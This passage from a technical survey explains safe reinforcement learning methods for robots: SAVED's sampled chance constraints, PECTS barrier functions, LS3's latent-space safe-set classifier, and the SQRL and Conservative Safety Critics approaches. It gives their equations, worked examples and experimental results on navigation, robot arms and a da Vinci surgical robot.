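This is a chance constraint on a single plan, with β chosen by the user. No formula gives this probability for a neural network model, so the planner estimates it by simulation:

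1. The planner draws a batch of action sequences from a Gaussian, as in the cross-entropy method.
2. It simulates each sequence several times. Every simulation uses one of the five networks throughout and draws each next state at random from that network's predicted distribution.
3. It applies the user's constraint check to the simulated states. If more than a fraction 1 − β of a sequence's simulations contain a violation, it discards the sequence.
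4. It also discards a sequence if any of its simulations ends outside the safe set.
5. It ranks the remaining sequences by their average cost, including the value at the end, and uses the best ones to draw the next batch.

When the run ends, SAVED retrains the dynamics and value networks on the enlarged dataset.

Each simulation uses one network throughout because, as Chua and colleagues argue, the true dynamics do not change from one step to the next. Each network is one guess at those dynamics, and each simulation predicts the outcome of the whole plan under that guess.

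Chua and colleagues found that 20 simulations per sequence were enough, which is four per network when spread evenly over five networks. At β = 0.8, the planner keeps a sequence even if four of its 20 simulations end in a collision, so it could keep a sequence for which one network predicts a collision every time. At β = 1, the planner rejects a sequence if even one simulation ends in a collision.

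### Why β = 1 does not remove the risk

Setting β = 1 requires every simulation to be free of violations, but this does not guarantee that the sequence is safe. A sequence with a 5% chance of violating a limit under the learned model still has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of passing all 20 simulations.

Searching over many sequences makes it more likely that some risky ones pass the test by luck. If a batch contains 400 sequences that each carry a 10% risk, about 49 of them will pass all 20 simulations. The planner then ranks those 49 by cost, and the lowest-cost ones often go close to an obstacle. Replanning helps because the robot repeats the test at the next step with new random draws, but this works only while the robot can still get away from the obstacle.

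More simulations would reduce this sampling error, but they wouldn't correct the model. If the training data contain no slippery floors, every simulation may predict good grip, however many are run. β also applies to only one plan, while the user cares about the whole episode. A risk of 0.1% per executed step adds up to about 10% over 100 steps.

A lower β gives the robot more freedom to explore, but in the navigation tests it led to many more collisions. On the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues still accepted some simulated violations, because the cables made the motion so hard to predict that a strict rule would have restricted exploration too much.

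### Navigation around obstacles

The four navigation tasks use a point mass that must reach a goal region of radius 1. Its state is two coordinates and two velocities, and it experiences drag and random disturbances. In the first task, it crosses open space from 100 units away. In the others, a large obstacle blocks the direct route, leaves a narrow channel near that route, or surrounds the goal except for a small entrance.

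Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately used poor demonstrations. For the first task, they provided 50 demonstrations, with an average cost of 73.9. In each one, a hand-tuned controller took a very indirect path for the first half, and a more efficient controller completed the rest.

All methods received the same demonstrations. One baseline only imitated them. Another was PETS with its dynamics model trained on the demonstrations, using either SAVED's 0-or-1 cost or a dense cost that rewards progress at every step. Both PETS versions also used SAVED's simulation-based constraint check. Two model-free methods, one based on soft actor-critic, cannot simulate violations in advance, so they received a very large cost for each violation instead.

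SAVED planned 15 steps ahead on all four tasks, while PETS with the 0-or-1 cost needed 25 to 35. PETS cannot choose between plans that stop short of the goal, because they all have the same total cost. SAVED compares such plans by the estimated values of the states where they end.

SAVED completed the tasks more reliably than every other reinforcement learning method that used the 0-or-1 cost, and it never violated a constraint in them. Imitation sometimes had a higher success rate but did not improve on the slow demonstrations. On two of the four tasks, PETS with a dense cost found a better solution than SAVED. The model-free methods made little progress at first, but after 10,000 iterations their best runs had a lower cost than SAVED's on some tasks. SAVED's advantage is therefore that it needs few attempts and few of them fail. Other methods may produce a faster final policy when there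 is a good dense cost or a simulator in which crashes do no harm.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also ran SAVED without the terminal safe set, and it completed the tasks far less often, especially with obstacles. This version kept the simulated constraint check, so the difference comes from what happens after the plan ends. Without the terminal set, the planner can choose an end state that has a low estimated value and no recorded way to the goal. The evidence is limited because each algorithm ran only three times per task and the point mass is a very simple system.

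### Robot arms and a surgical knot

Thananjeyan and colleagues then tested SAVED on two simulated robot tasks. In one, a seven-joint arm had to reach a small ball. In the other, a robot had to pick up a block and carry it to a target. SAVED learned faster and more steadily than the baselines, though, as in navigation, the model-free methods could match or outperform it after 10,000 iterations. Neither task had obstacles or other limits on the state, so these results concern learning speed and provide little evidence about safety.

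The hardware test used a da Vinci robot to tie a surgical knot. One arm wraps a thread around the other, which then grasps the loose end and pulls it through. SAVED controlled only the wrapping arm, where a better path could save the most time, and a hand-written program moved the other arm. The constraint kept the wrapping arm near a reference path so that SAVED could smooth the demonstrated motion without losing the wrap.

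Over the first 50 training iterations, which took less than an hour, SAVED succeeded in more than 75% of attempts, while the baselines succeeded in less than 5%. PETS rarely violated the constraint, so it would look like a good method for this task if judged by violation rate alone, but it almost never tied the knot. Soft actor-critic violated the constraint in nearly every attempt.

The finished controller tied the knot in 20 of 20 trials, at an average cost of 21.9, about 36% below the demonstrations' 34. Twenty successes are a strong result for a robot that learned on real hardware, although a controller with a 5% failure rate would also complete 20 trials without failing about a third of the time. Safety during training also matters, and up to a quarter of the training attempts failed, either because the arm violated a constraint or because it did not finish the task.

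### Learning the constraint check as well

SAVED learns how the robot moves and which states lead to the goal, but the user must still define what counts as a violation. For an obstacle, this requires a map accurate enough to check states that the robot has only simulated, and a robot entering an unfamiliar room has no such map.

Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove this requirement with a method called PECTS. It also uses a probabilistic ensemble and discards unsafe simulated sequences. Instead of a supplied check, it trains a network h on nearby states that a laser range sensor has labelled safe or unsafe. Training makes h positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. An action from state s to s′ should satisfy

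E[h(s′)] ≥ 0.95 h(s)

Such an h is called a control barrier function. The condition allows the robot to take large steps towards an obstacle when it is far away and h is large, but only small ones close to the boundary. PECTS subtracts a term for the predicted spread of s′ before checking the condition, and every simulation must pass at every step. If no sequence passes after five searches, the robot ignores its task and looks for actions that restore the safety margin.

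Kaypak and colleagues trained PECTS for 500 episodes on each of six simulated tasks, in which one of three vehicle models had to follow a circular path or reach a goal. They then tested five trained policies per task for 200 episodes each. None of the 6,000 test episodes contained a violation. A version of PETS with a learned collision classifier and a large penalty was also safe in five of the tasks, but only 89.5% of its episodes were safe when a simulated car had to drive in a circle near walls. The classifier only detects collisions within the planning horizon, while PECTS's barrier restricts how the car approaches the wall.

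The results describe finished policies, but early in training the planner sometimes found no acceptable sequence and fell back on its recovery mode. The method also relied on engineering knowledge built into the sensor, not only on learning. For the vehicle with momentum, Kaypak and colleagues enlarged the robot's outline in proportion to the square of its speed towards the obstacle, which is how braking distance grows. They list the need for such elaborate sensors as a limitation.

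### What remains of the guarantees

The LMPC proofs rely on an exact model or a known bound on disturbances, so they do not apply to SAVED. Thananjeyan (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets*, states that the theoretical guarantees no longer hold when the dynamics are unknown, but argues from the experiments that some of the properties remain in practice.

Kaypak and colleagues express the effect of model error as an inequality. Let m be the margin by which an action passes the check in the learned model, and let e be an upper bound on the effect of model error on that check. The real robot then satisfies

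E[h(s′)] ≥ 0.95 h(s) + m − e

If the margin m is at least e, the barrier condition also holds in reality. Training encourages a positive margin on the recorded data, but nobody knows e for states the robot has not visited, where e matters most.

Even if the condition holds at every step, the resulting bound on the probability of leaving the safe set covers only a short time. In an example with a simulated car, an existing bound stayed close to 1 throughout, so it was useless. A new bound by Kaypak and colleagues was close to 0 when it covered the next 25 steps, or half a second, but rose near the walls when it covered 40 or 50 steps. A whole episode lasted 1,000 steps. Kaypak and colleagues computed these bounds from the true distribution of the disturbances, which a robot in an unknown environment would not have.

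Stronger proofs are possible under other assumptions. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves safety at all times for a nonlinear system whose dynamics the agent learns as it acts. The agent tracks the set of all dynamics functions consistent with its data and executes only policies that are safe for every function in the set. As data accumulate, that set shrinks and the safe set can grow. The proof requires a known safe set at the start and dynamics that satisfy a specified regularity condition. SAVED, by contrast, uses five networks as estimates of the dynamics, and the true dynamics may differ from all of them.

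SAVED also assumes a fixed goal and nearly the same start in every run, as in assembly or suturing. ABC-LMPC relaxes this assumption but again assumes known dynamics. The safe set limits SAVED to systems with few state variables, all of which the robot can measure. An even grid with ten points per dimension needs 10,000 points for the four-dimensional navigation task and 100 trillion for the positions and velocities of a seven-joint arm. Demonstrations cover only a thin path through such a large space, so a radius around each recorded state either excludes most useful states or must be large enough to include unsafe ones.

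## How LS3 learns a safe set from camera images

A camera image contains thousands of numbers, and none of them directly gives the robot's position or the shape of a cable. *LS3* (Latent Space Safe Sets; Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) keeps the SAVED planner but compresses each image into 32 numbers and plans with those. It also replaces the radius around recorded states with a trained classifier.

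### Why distances and convex hulls fail on images

Each LS3 image has 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers. Suppose the robot appears as a small dark dot on a pale floor. Moving the dot by its own width changes the pixels it leaves and the pixels it enters. Moving it across the room changes just as many pixels, so both moves produce the same distance between images. A radius large enough to include the neighbouring position would therefore include almost every other position too.

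A convex hull of the images contains some that match no real state and leaves out most new real ones. For example, the average of two images with the robot in different places shows two half-transparent robots. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, the hull is likely to contain a new point only with more than about 2^(d/2)/d samples. With 12,288 dimensions, that is roughly 10¹⁸⁴⁵ images.

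The hull of a set of training images can leave out nearly all new images even after compression, although real images vary in fewer ways than random points. Balestriero and colleagues passed standard photo collections through a trained image network and kept 30 of its output numbers, close to the 32 that LS3 uses. For CIFAR, a set of small photographs, the hull of 50,000 training images then contained almost none of the test images. With ten numbers, it contained 92% of them.

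A kernel density check also takes a lot of computation, because it compares a planned state with every stored one. In LS3's block-pushing task, 500 demonstrations of up to 150 steps give up to 75,000 stored states. The planner tests 100,000 simulated end states to choose each action, which would take up to 7.5 billion comparisons. A classifier takes the same computation per check however many examples it was trained on, and it can represent a set with holes and curved edges.

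### What LS3 learns

LS3 trains six kinds of model.

| Model | Output | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 32 numbers describing an image | All recorded images |
| Dynamics | Distribution over the next latent state | All recorded steps |
| Value function | Discounted reward still to come | Mainly demonstrations and the robot's own runs |
| Goal classifier | Whether the state is in the goal | Final states of successful runs, and other states |
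| Constraint classifier | Probability that the state breaks a limit | States that broke a limit, and states that did not |
| Safe-set classifier | Score for being able to finish the task from the state | All runs, successful and failed |

The encoder is half of a variational autoencoder. It turns an image into a mean and a variance for each of the 32 numbers and draws a random sample from that distribution. A decoder then tries to rebuild the image from the sample. Training minimises

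‖rebuilt image − original‖² + β × KL

The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal distribution. Wilcox and colleagues set β to one millionth, so the rebuilding error dominated. They trained the encoder once, before the robot acted, and retrained the other models after every few runs. Changing the number of latent dimensions made little difference.

The reconstruction error weights every pixel equally, whether or not it matters for safety. The latent state also can't capture information that is missing from the encoder's input. A single image doesn't show speed, for example, so in the robot-arm task the encoder receives several consecutive frames. Temperature is harder to recover. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) found in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* that a safety filter using only colour images let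 wax overheat in 85% of trials.

Like SAVED, LS3 uses ensembles of networks for its dynamics and value models, but it checks constraints differently. In SAVED, the user supplied a function that could test any simulated state. LS3 simulates latent states, which may not correspond to valid images, so it needs such a function only for the robot's real, current state and trains the constraint classifier to check the simulated ones. Training the classifier requires recorded violations, which SAVED did not need. For the simulated navigation task, Wilcox and colleagues collected 50 runs that deliberately steered into the obstacle.

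### The recursive target

An ideal safe-set label would be 1 if the robot could reach the goal from a state and 0 otherwise, but the recordings only show whether it did. Labeling each state by whether its run succeeded therefore marks every state on a failed run as unsafe, including those the robot passed through long before its mistake.

One step of reasoning recovers some of the lost information. If the robot moved from s to s′, and it can finish the task from s′, then it could also have finished from s. In a deterministic system, the ideal label at s is therefore at least as large as the ideal label at s′. Nobody knows the ideal label at s′, so LS3 substitutes the classifier's own prediction f(s′) and multiplies it by a discount γ_S below 1:

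target for f(s) = max( label(s), γ_S f(s′) )

Because predictions lie between 0 and 1, the target is 1 on a successful run and γ_S f(s′) on a failed one. The targets change along with the predictions, as in temporal-difference learning.

Suppose nine successful runs pass through a point C beside an obstacle. In a tenth run, the robot drives from A to B to C, then turns the wrong way and hits the obstacle at D. No other run visits A or B. A network trained on conflicting labels for the same state learns their average, so it predicts 0.9 at C. The table shows the predictions after training with γ_S = 0.9.

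| State | With the plain label | With the recursive target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

With the plain label, the planner would avoid ending a plan at B, even though the robot can drive from B to C and then copy any of the nine successful runs. The recursive target, with a threshold of 0.8, puts B in the safe set and leaves A just outside it.

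The discount also keeps the prediction for D at zero. In these experiments, the agent stays frozen from a violation until the episode ends, so the state after D is D itself. The equation for D is therefore f(D) = γ_S f(D), whose only solution is 0 when γ_S is below 1. Without a discount, any value would satisfy it, including 1.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) studied this ambiguity in a related equation in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*. In their equation, an action is unsafe if the current state is a violation or if every action at the next state is unsafe. Without a discount, the equation has several solutions, including one that marks everything as unsafe. They proved that, for deterministic systems with a finite number of actions, every other solution defines a region in which the agent can stay safe forever. To steer a network away from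 the solution that marks everything as unsafe, they add states already known to be safe to its training data.

Castellano and colleagues object that discounting makes the learned set less accurate, and in LS3 it also makes the set smaller. With γ_S = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.8, a state seen only in failed runs must be within two steps of a state with a prediction of 1 to be in the set. LS3's set also excludes some states where the robot can avoid violations. For example, a parked robot that can never finish its task is safe but lies outside the set. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) instead identifies the latent states from which failure is unavoidable.

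### When the next state was reached by luck

The recursive target assumes that the robot could repeat the recorded step. Suppose the robot is sliding towards the obstacle at a point E, and a disturbance pushes it clear to C only one time in ten. If the only recorded run through E is a lucky one that later fails for another reason, E receives a target of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and joins the safe set, even though nine in ten future attempts from E would end in a crash. The error also spreads backwards, because a state that leads to E receives 0.9 times E's prediction. The plain label has the same weakness whenever a lucky run goes on to reach the goal.

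More data only partly solves the problem. With ten recorded runs through E, one reaching C and nine crashing, the average target falls to 0.08. At another point, F, the robot steered correctly in one run out of ten and crashed in the rest. F is safe because the robot can choose the correct steering every time, yet its average target is also 0.08. The safe-set classifier does not receive the action as an input, so it cannot distinguish crashes caused by chance, as at E, from crashes caused by poor steering, as at F.

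*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows a similar confusion in methods that imitate the actions behind high-reward runs. In its example, one action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble sometimes gives 1 but averages -2.5. A model that imitates all runs with a reward of 1 chooses the gamble a third of the time, however much data it has, so its average reward is -0.17.

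A classifier that takes both the state and the action would distinguish E from F. For a fixed state and action, the next state depends only on chance, so averaging over the recorded outcomes is correct. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) trained such a classifier to predict the discounted probability of future success under the current policy. They wanted to specify tasks through examples of success and did not apply the classifier to safe sets.

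Chance probably had little effect in LS3's navigation task, where the random disturbance had a standard deviation of 0.125 units per step and the goal had a radius of 3 units and lay 120 units from the start. The training target would be less reliable on a slippery floor or among moving people.

### Planning with two chance constraints

At each step, LS3 encodes the current image as z₀ and searches for H actions that solve

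maximise E[ g(z₁) + … + g(z_H−1) + V(z_H) ]

subject to:

P( f(z_H) ≥ c ) ≥ 1 − ε

P( z_i breaks a limit ) ≤ δ, for each i from 0 to H − 1

Here g is the goal classifier, V is the value function, and f is the safe-set classifier, with threshold c. Wilcox and colleagues use one symbol for both c and ε, which is confusing because lowering c makes the safe set larger, while lowering ε makes the requirement stricter.

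As in SAVED, the planner estimates both probabilities by simulation. It simulates each action sequence 20 times. Its cross-entropy search runs for five rounds, with 1,000 sequences per round in the simulated tasks.

Wilcox and colleagues set δ to 0.2. As written, this limit applies to each planned state separately, whereas SAVED limited the risk of the whole plan. With H = 5, up to 20% of the simulations could violate a constraint at each of the four future states before the end of the plan. If a different 20% did so each time, the plan would still pass even though 80% of all the simulations contained a violation.

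Sometimes no sampled sequence ends in the safe set. LS3 then multiplies the threshold c by 0.8 and restarts the search, so c drops from 0.8 to 0.64, then to 0.51, and so on until some plan passes. Unlike LMPC, LS3 has no proof that a valid plan always exists. Relaxing the requirement lets the robot keep moving, but the requirement is weakest when the robot is far from anything it has done successfully, which is when a strict one would be most useful. The recovery mode in PECTS is a more cautious response to a failed search.

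### Results in simulation and on a surgical robot

Wilcox and colleagues tested LS3 on three simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In navigation, a point had to get around a large central obstacle, and the 50 demonstrations took a long detour. In reaching, a two-joint arm had to move its tip to a goal without entering a forbidden zone. In sequential pushing, a robot had to push three blocks forward without knocking them off the table. Pushing required the most data, with 500 demonstrations and 300 other runs containing random actions, violations or both.

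The first baseline was soft actor-critic, pretrained on the demonstrations. The second added Recovery RL to soft actor-critic, training a separate policy to return to safety. The third, AWAC, learned a policy from all the offline data and then continued training it online. The table shows the share of training episodes in which each method completed the task. The baseline figures are as reprinted by Thananjeyan, a co-author.

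| Method | Navigation | Reaching | Sequential pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 0.363 | 0.502 | 0.425 |
| Soft actor-critic with Recovery RL | 0.184 | 0.473 | 0.466 |
| AWAC | 0.312 | 0.255 | 0.006 |
| LS3 without the safe set | 0.818 | 0.736 | 0.366 |
| LS3 | 0.988 | 0.870 | 0.648 |

The safe set made the largest difference in pushing, where it raised the success rate from 0.366 to 0.648. That gap is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Without the safe set, LS3 did worse than soft actor-critic on this task, even though it still had its learned dynamics, value function and constraint classifier. A three-step plan covers only a small part of pushing three blocks, so much depends on where the plan ends.

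These rates cover all of training, so methods that learn faster score higher. Both soft actor-critic versions eventually reached rewards similar to LS3's, but needed many more attempts. A higher success rate does not always mean fewer violations. In the pushing task, the soft actor-critic baselines violated constraints less often than LS3, probably because they made less progress and spent less time near danger.

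The physical test used a da Vinci robot, which had to guide the end of a cable to a target without the cable or the arm touching an obstacle. The robot received an image mask that isolated the cable and 420 demonstrations that stayed well clear of the obstacle. Across three seeds, LS3 soon found faster routes than the demonstrations. It completed the task far more often and violated constraints less often than the two soft actor-critic baselines, which barely learned the task. Three seeds on one task are a small sample, but simulated results could not show that the method works on a real cable, because its bending is hard to model.

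### Which parts of LS3 matter

To test the recursive target, Wilcox and colleagues trained a version of LS3 with the plain label instead. This version performed about as well as the original in navigation, but it learned substantially more slowly in reaching and did significantly worse in pushing.

The discount γ_S may explain part of this pattern. It was 0.9 for pushing and 0.3 for navigation and reaching. At 0.3, a state known only from failed runs cannot score above 0.3, so it stays outside the safe set unless the planner lowers the threshold several times. The recursive target could therefore add only a few states in navigation. It still helped in the reaching task, perhaps by raising the scores of states that both successful and failed runs had passed through.

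The planning horizon also needed tuning. In the pushing task, a one-step horizon gave fast early learning but little later improvement, because every next state had to be in the safe set. A three-step horizon worked best. With longer horizons, the robot strayed too far from its past successes and errors in the dynamics model built up, so it could not complete the task reliably. A longer horizon does not cause these problems in LMPC, which uses an exact model.

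Raising the safe-set threshold generally improved performance in the pushing task, but performance fell when the threshold was too high because the planner steered toward isolated peaks in the classifier's output. LS3 uses a single network for the safe set, so it can't use disagreement between networks to detect that such a peak may be an error. Choosing thresholds by trial and error also gives no stated error rate. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for constraint classifiers by setting the threshold with held-out examples of violations.

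## How SQRL and Conservative Safety Critics predict failure

LS3's safe-set classifier scores a state by whether the robot could finish its task from there. Two other methods instead score each action by how likely it is to lead to a violation. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), and *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced Conservative Safety Critics (CSC).

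In both methods, a policy proposes an action, a safety critic estimates its risk, and the agent tries another action if the risk is too high. Neither method plans ahead with a model. The critic learns from a signal that only marks whether a violation has occurred, so the user doesn't need to provide an obstacle map or demonstrations, but the agent must commit some violations for the critic to learn from. SQRL moves most of these violations to a setting where they do little harm, while Conservative Safety Critics (CSC) learns in the task environment and biases its critic towards predicting danger.

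### The safety critic's equation

Let I(s) be 1 if state s breaks a limit and 0 otherwise. SQRL and Conservative Safety Critics both end an episode at the first violation. Each episode therefore contains at most one violation, so the expected sum of I(s) over an episode equals the probability of a violation.

Let T be the number of steps until the violation. The critic estimates the average of γᵀ, counting 0 for every run without a violation, if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If s is itself a violation, T is 0 and the score is 1. Otherwise the agent moves to s′ and takes an action a′ from its policy, and the violation is one step closer. This gives the critic's Bellman equation:

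Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ]

The factor 1 − I(s) ends the recursion at a violation. Training moves the score of each recorded action towards the right-hand side of the equation. After a fall, training first raises the score of the action just before it, and later updates raise the scores of earlier actions.

Because the critic takes the action as an input, it can distinguish bad luck from a poor choice of action, unlike LS3's classifier. But its score still depends on what the policy does later, unlike a worst-case safety value. An action can score badly because the policy tends to act unsafely afterwards, even if a more careful agent could still avoid failure.

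### The effect of discounting

With γ = 1, the score would be the probability of a violation. As in LS3, a discount below 1 gives the equation a single solution, but it also lowers the score when the violation is far in the future. The table shows the score of an action that is certain to lead to a violation.

| Steps until the violation | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
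| 5 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.61 |

If the agent rejects actions that score above 0.4 and γ = 0.9, an action certain to lead to a violation in ten steps scores 0.35, so the agent can take it. The score first exceeds 0.4 when the violation is eight steps away. A robot that can stop in five steps still has time to avoid the violation then, but one that needs nine does not.

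An action with a 39% chance of a violation at the next step and no danger after that also scores 0.35. A fixed threshold treats it the same as an action certain to lead to a violation in ten steps, although an engineer would probably want to respond to them differently.

SQRL's default discount is 0.7 and its default threshold is 0.1. A fall that is certain in six steps scores 0.12 and one that is certain in seven scores 0.08, so the filter effectively covers only the next six steps. Episodes for SQRL's walking robot last up to 500 steps. The short range makes the critic easier to train, because training has to link each fall to only a few earlier actions. A short range works if the robot can still recover in those few steps.

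### How SQRL transfers a critic to a new task

SQRL first trains a policy and a critic together on an easier or less dangerous version of the task. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest using a simulator, moving the robot slowly, or having a person stand by. The policy learns by soft actor-critic, which rewards varied actions as well as task success, so the data cover many states and include violations.

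The critic filters the policy's actions during this phase too. If π(a | s) is the policy's original probability of choosing a, the filtered policy π̄ is

π̄(a | s) ∝ π(a | s), if Q_safe(s, a) ≤ ε

π̄(a | s) = 0, if Q_safe(s, a) > ε

The agent samples several actions, discards those that score above the threshold ε, and picks among the rest, favouring those to which the policy gives higher probability. If none passes, it takes the action with the lowest score. During pre-training, it picks actions that score just below the threshold, because their outcomes are the most informative about where the boundary lies.

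The agent then moves to the new task, where violations count. It keeps the filter and continues to train the policy on the new reward. The training objective also includes a term

ν ( ε − Q_safe(s, a) )

where ν is a weight that training adjusts. This term lowers the objective when the policy proposes actions above the threshold, so the policy itself learns to propose fewer of them. The pseudocode for this phase updates the policy and the weights but not the critic, so the critic's estimates still describe the pre-training environment.

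### Why reckless data make the critic too pessimistic

Suppose a robot drives carefully to the edge of a table. From there it can turn back, which is safe, or drive on, in which case it falls at the next step. An early, reckless policy drives on half the time. With γ = 0.9, driving on scores 0.9 and turning back scores 0. The careful move towards the edge therefore scores

0.9 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.405

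With a threshold of 0.4, the filter rejects this move, even though the robot could turn back every time. A critic trained on all the experience from early training would contain many such errors, so the robot would avoid large areas that are safe for a competent policy.

SQRL addresses this by training the critic on the filtered policy. At the edge, the critic gives continuing forward a failure probability of 0.9, so the filter removes that action and the robot always turns back. The careful move toward the edge therefore now has a predicted failure probability of 0, and the filter lets the robot approach the edge.

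The remedy is circular, because the filter depends on the critic and the critic evaluates the filtered policy. Early in training, the critic rates most actions as dangerous, so the filter would reject nearly all of them. In their implementation, Srinivasan and colleagues therefore collect the critic's training runs with the filtered policy, but draw the next action a′ from the unfiltered policy when they compute the target for a step. In the table example, the target for the careful move would still be 0.405 until the policy itself stopped driving over the edge. They also train the critic only on recent runs, which leaves out the most reckless ones. On the walking robot, updating the critic with these runs made falls during pre-training less frequent on average and led to a much higher reward on the new task.

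### What SQRL's guarantee assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the filtered policy's discounted probability of a violation stays below ε throughout training on the new task. The proof uses four assumptions that they say they do not make in the experiments. The critic must be exact, and its training data must cover every state and action the agent meets later. Any action that can cause a violation at the next step must do so with a probability above ε. Every non-violating state must have at least one action that can lead to another non-violating state.

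The last assumption rules out much of the original problem, because in a deterministic system it implies that no state is irrecoverable. A car that can no longer brake in time to avoid a wall violates the assumption at the last moment before impact, when every action ends in a collision. The result also limits a discounted probability, so with γ = 0.7, a policy that always falls at step seven has a discounted violation probability of 0.08, within the limit of 0.1.

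### SQRL's results in simulation

In the first of three simulated domains, a point had to reach a goal despite noise in its actions. The shortest route crossed a narrow bridge between two lava pits, and a longer detour avoided the pits. In the second, a small four-legged robot called Minitaur learned to walk at 0.3 m/s during pre-training and then had to reach 0.4 m/s without falling. In the third, a five-fingered hand with 24 joints had to turn a cube further than in pre-training without dropping it.

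Srinivasan and colleagues compared SQRL with soft actor-critic and four methods designed to limit risk, including constrained policy optimization (CPO), which restricts each policy update to keep the expected cost within a limit. Every method went through the same two training phases. In navigation, all methods learned the task, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with a fall rate of about 1%. The Minitaur robot fell in about 5% of episodes with SQRL and about three times as often with soft actor-critic. SQRL also learned the Minitaur task faster, probably because a fall ends the episode and cuts off its reward. In the cube task, SQRL dropped the cube least often, but soft actor-critic performed the task better.

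These rates cover only the second phase. For Minitaur, the first phase lasted 500,000 steps, like the second, and the 5% doesn't include falls from that phase. If pre-training takes place in a simulator, these falls do no harm, but a critic trained there may be wrong about a real robot. Srinivasan and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by raising the friction under Minitaur's feet by 25%, and SQRL still worked.

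The threshold ε gives the user some control over risk. In the navigation task with stronger noise, an agent with ε = 0.05 took the detour, while an agent with ε = 0.2 crossed between the pits.

### Conservative Q-learning with its sign reversed

CSC has no separate phase in which failures are acceptable, so its critic has to estimate the risk of actions while it still has little data. The critic can err in either direction, but underestimating risk is more dangerous. CSC reduces underestimates with a technique that *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) developed for rewards.

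An offline agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, and it cannot discover the error by trying the action. Conservative Q-learning therefore adds a loss term that lowers the estimated values of actions the policy would choose and raises those of actions in the dataset.

For a safety critic, high values are bad, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign of this term. Their critic Q_C minimises

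α ( E_data[Q_C] − E_policy[Q_C] ) + ½ E[ (Q_C − target)² ]

Both averages in the first part are over recorded states. E_data uses the recorded actions, and E_policy uses actions from the current policy. The second part is the ordinary Bellman error, and α sets the strength of the bias.

The effect is easy to calculate if the critic is a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Setting the derivative to zero gives

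Q_C(s, a) = target + α ( π(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1 )

where β(a | s) is the share of the recorded actions in state s that were a. Suppose half the recorded actions in some state are "brake" and half are "accelerate", while the current policy brakes 75% of the time. With α = 0.5, the value in the CSC experiments, the risk of braking rises by 0.25 and the risk of accelerating falls by 0.25. The average under the policy still rises, by 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.125.

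The bias is therefore conservative on average but not for every action. In this example, the critic underestimates the risk of accelerating, which may be the more dangerous choice. Kumar and colleagues prove a corresponding result for rewards, in which the estimated average value under the policy is a lower bound on the true average, but the values of single actions can be overestimated. They accept this because a bound on every action would be more pessimistic than policy training requires. A filter, however, checks actions one at a time. The conservative bias is strongest for actions that are likely under the policy but rare in the data, because the ratio π/β is then large.

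### How CSC filters actions and updates the policy

The user chooses χ, the highest acceptable probability that an episode ends in a violation. After each round of episodes, CSC measures the violation rate F and sets the threshold for the next round to

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − F)

The agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy, looking for one with Q_C ≤ ε. If none passes, it executes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

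This threshold is far stricter than SQRL's. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.05 and a measured violation rate of 2%, it is 0.0003. Even a violation that is certain to happen 500 steps ahead has a discounted value of 0.0066 and would fail the test, so discounting lets few violations pass. However, it is difficult for a neural network to estimate risk accurately enough to distinguish 0.0003 from 0.003. If the violation rate exceeds χ, the threshold becomes negative, which no probability can satisfy, so the agent would always fall back on the least risky action it has sampled.

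CSC also includes safety in the policy update. The advantage A of an action is the difference between its value and the average value of the old policy's actions in the same state. Each update solves

maximise E[ A_reward ] − λ ( F + E[ A_risk ] / (1 − γ) − χ )

The expression in brackets is the predicted violation rate of the new policy minus the allowed rate, χ. Dividing by 1 − γ converts a change in risk per step into a change over a long run. The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how heavily risk is penalized, and it should rise while the predicted rate is above χ and fall while it is below.

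A second condition keeps the new policy close to the old one by requiring that their average KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, not exceed δ. This limit is necessary because the prediction uses states that the old policy visited. A very different policy would reach other states, where the prediction could be wrong.

### The bound on failure probability

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the violation rate after each update is at most

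χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ M/(1 − γ)²

The table gives the size of each term at γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and χ = 0.03 or 0.05, the settings in their experiments.

| Term | Meaning | Size |
|---|---|---|
| χ | Allowed violation rate | 0.03 or 0.05 |
| ζ | Sampling error in the measured violation rate | Shrinks with more data |
| Δ/(1 − γ) | Reduction because the critic overestimates risk by Δ on average | 100 Δ |
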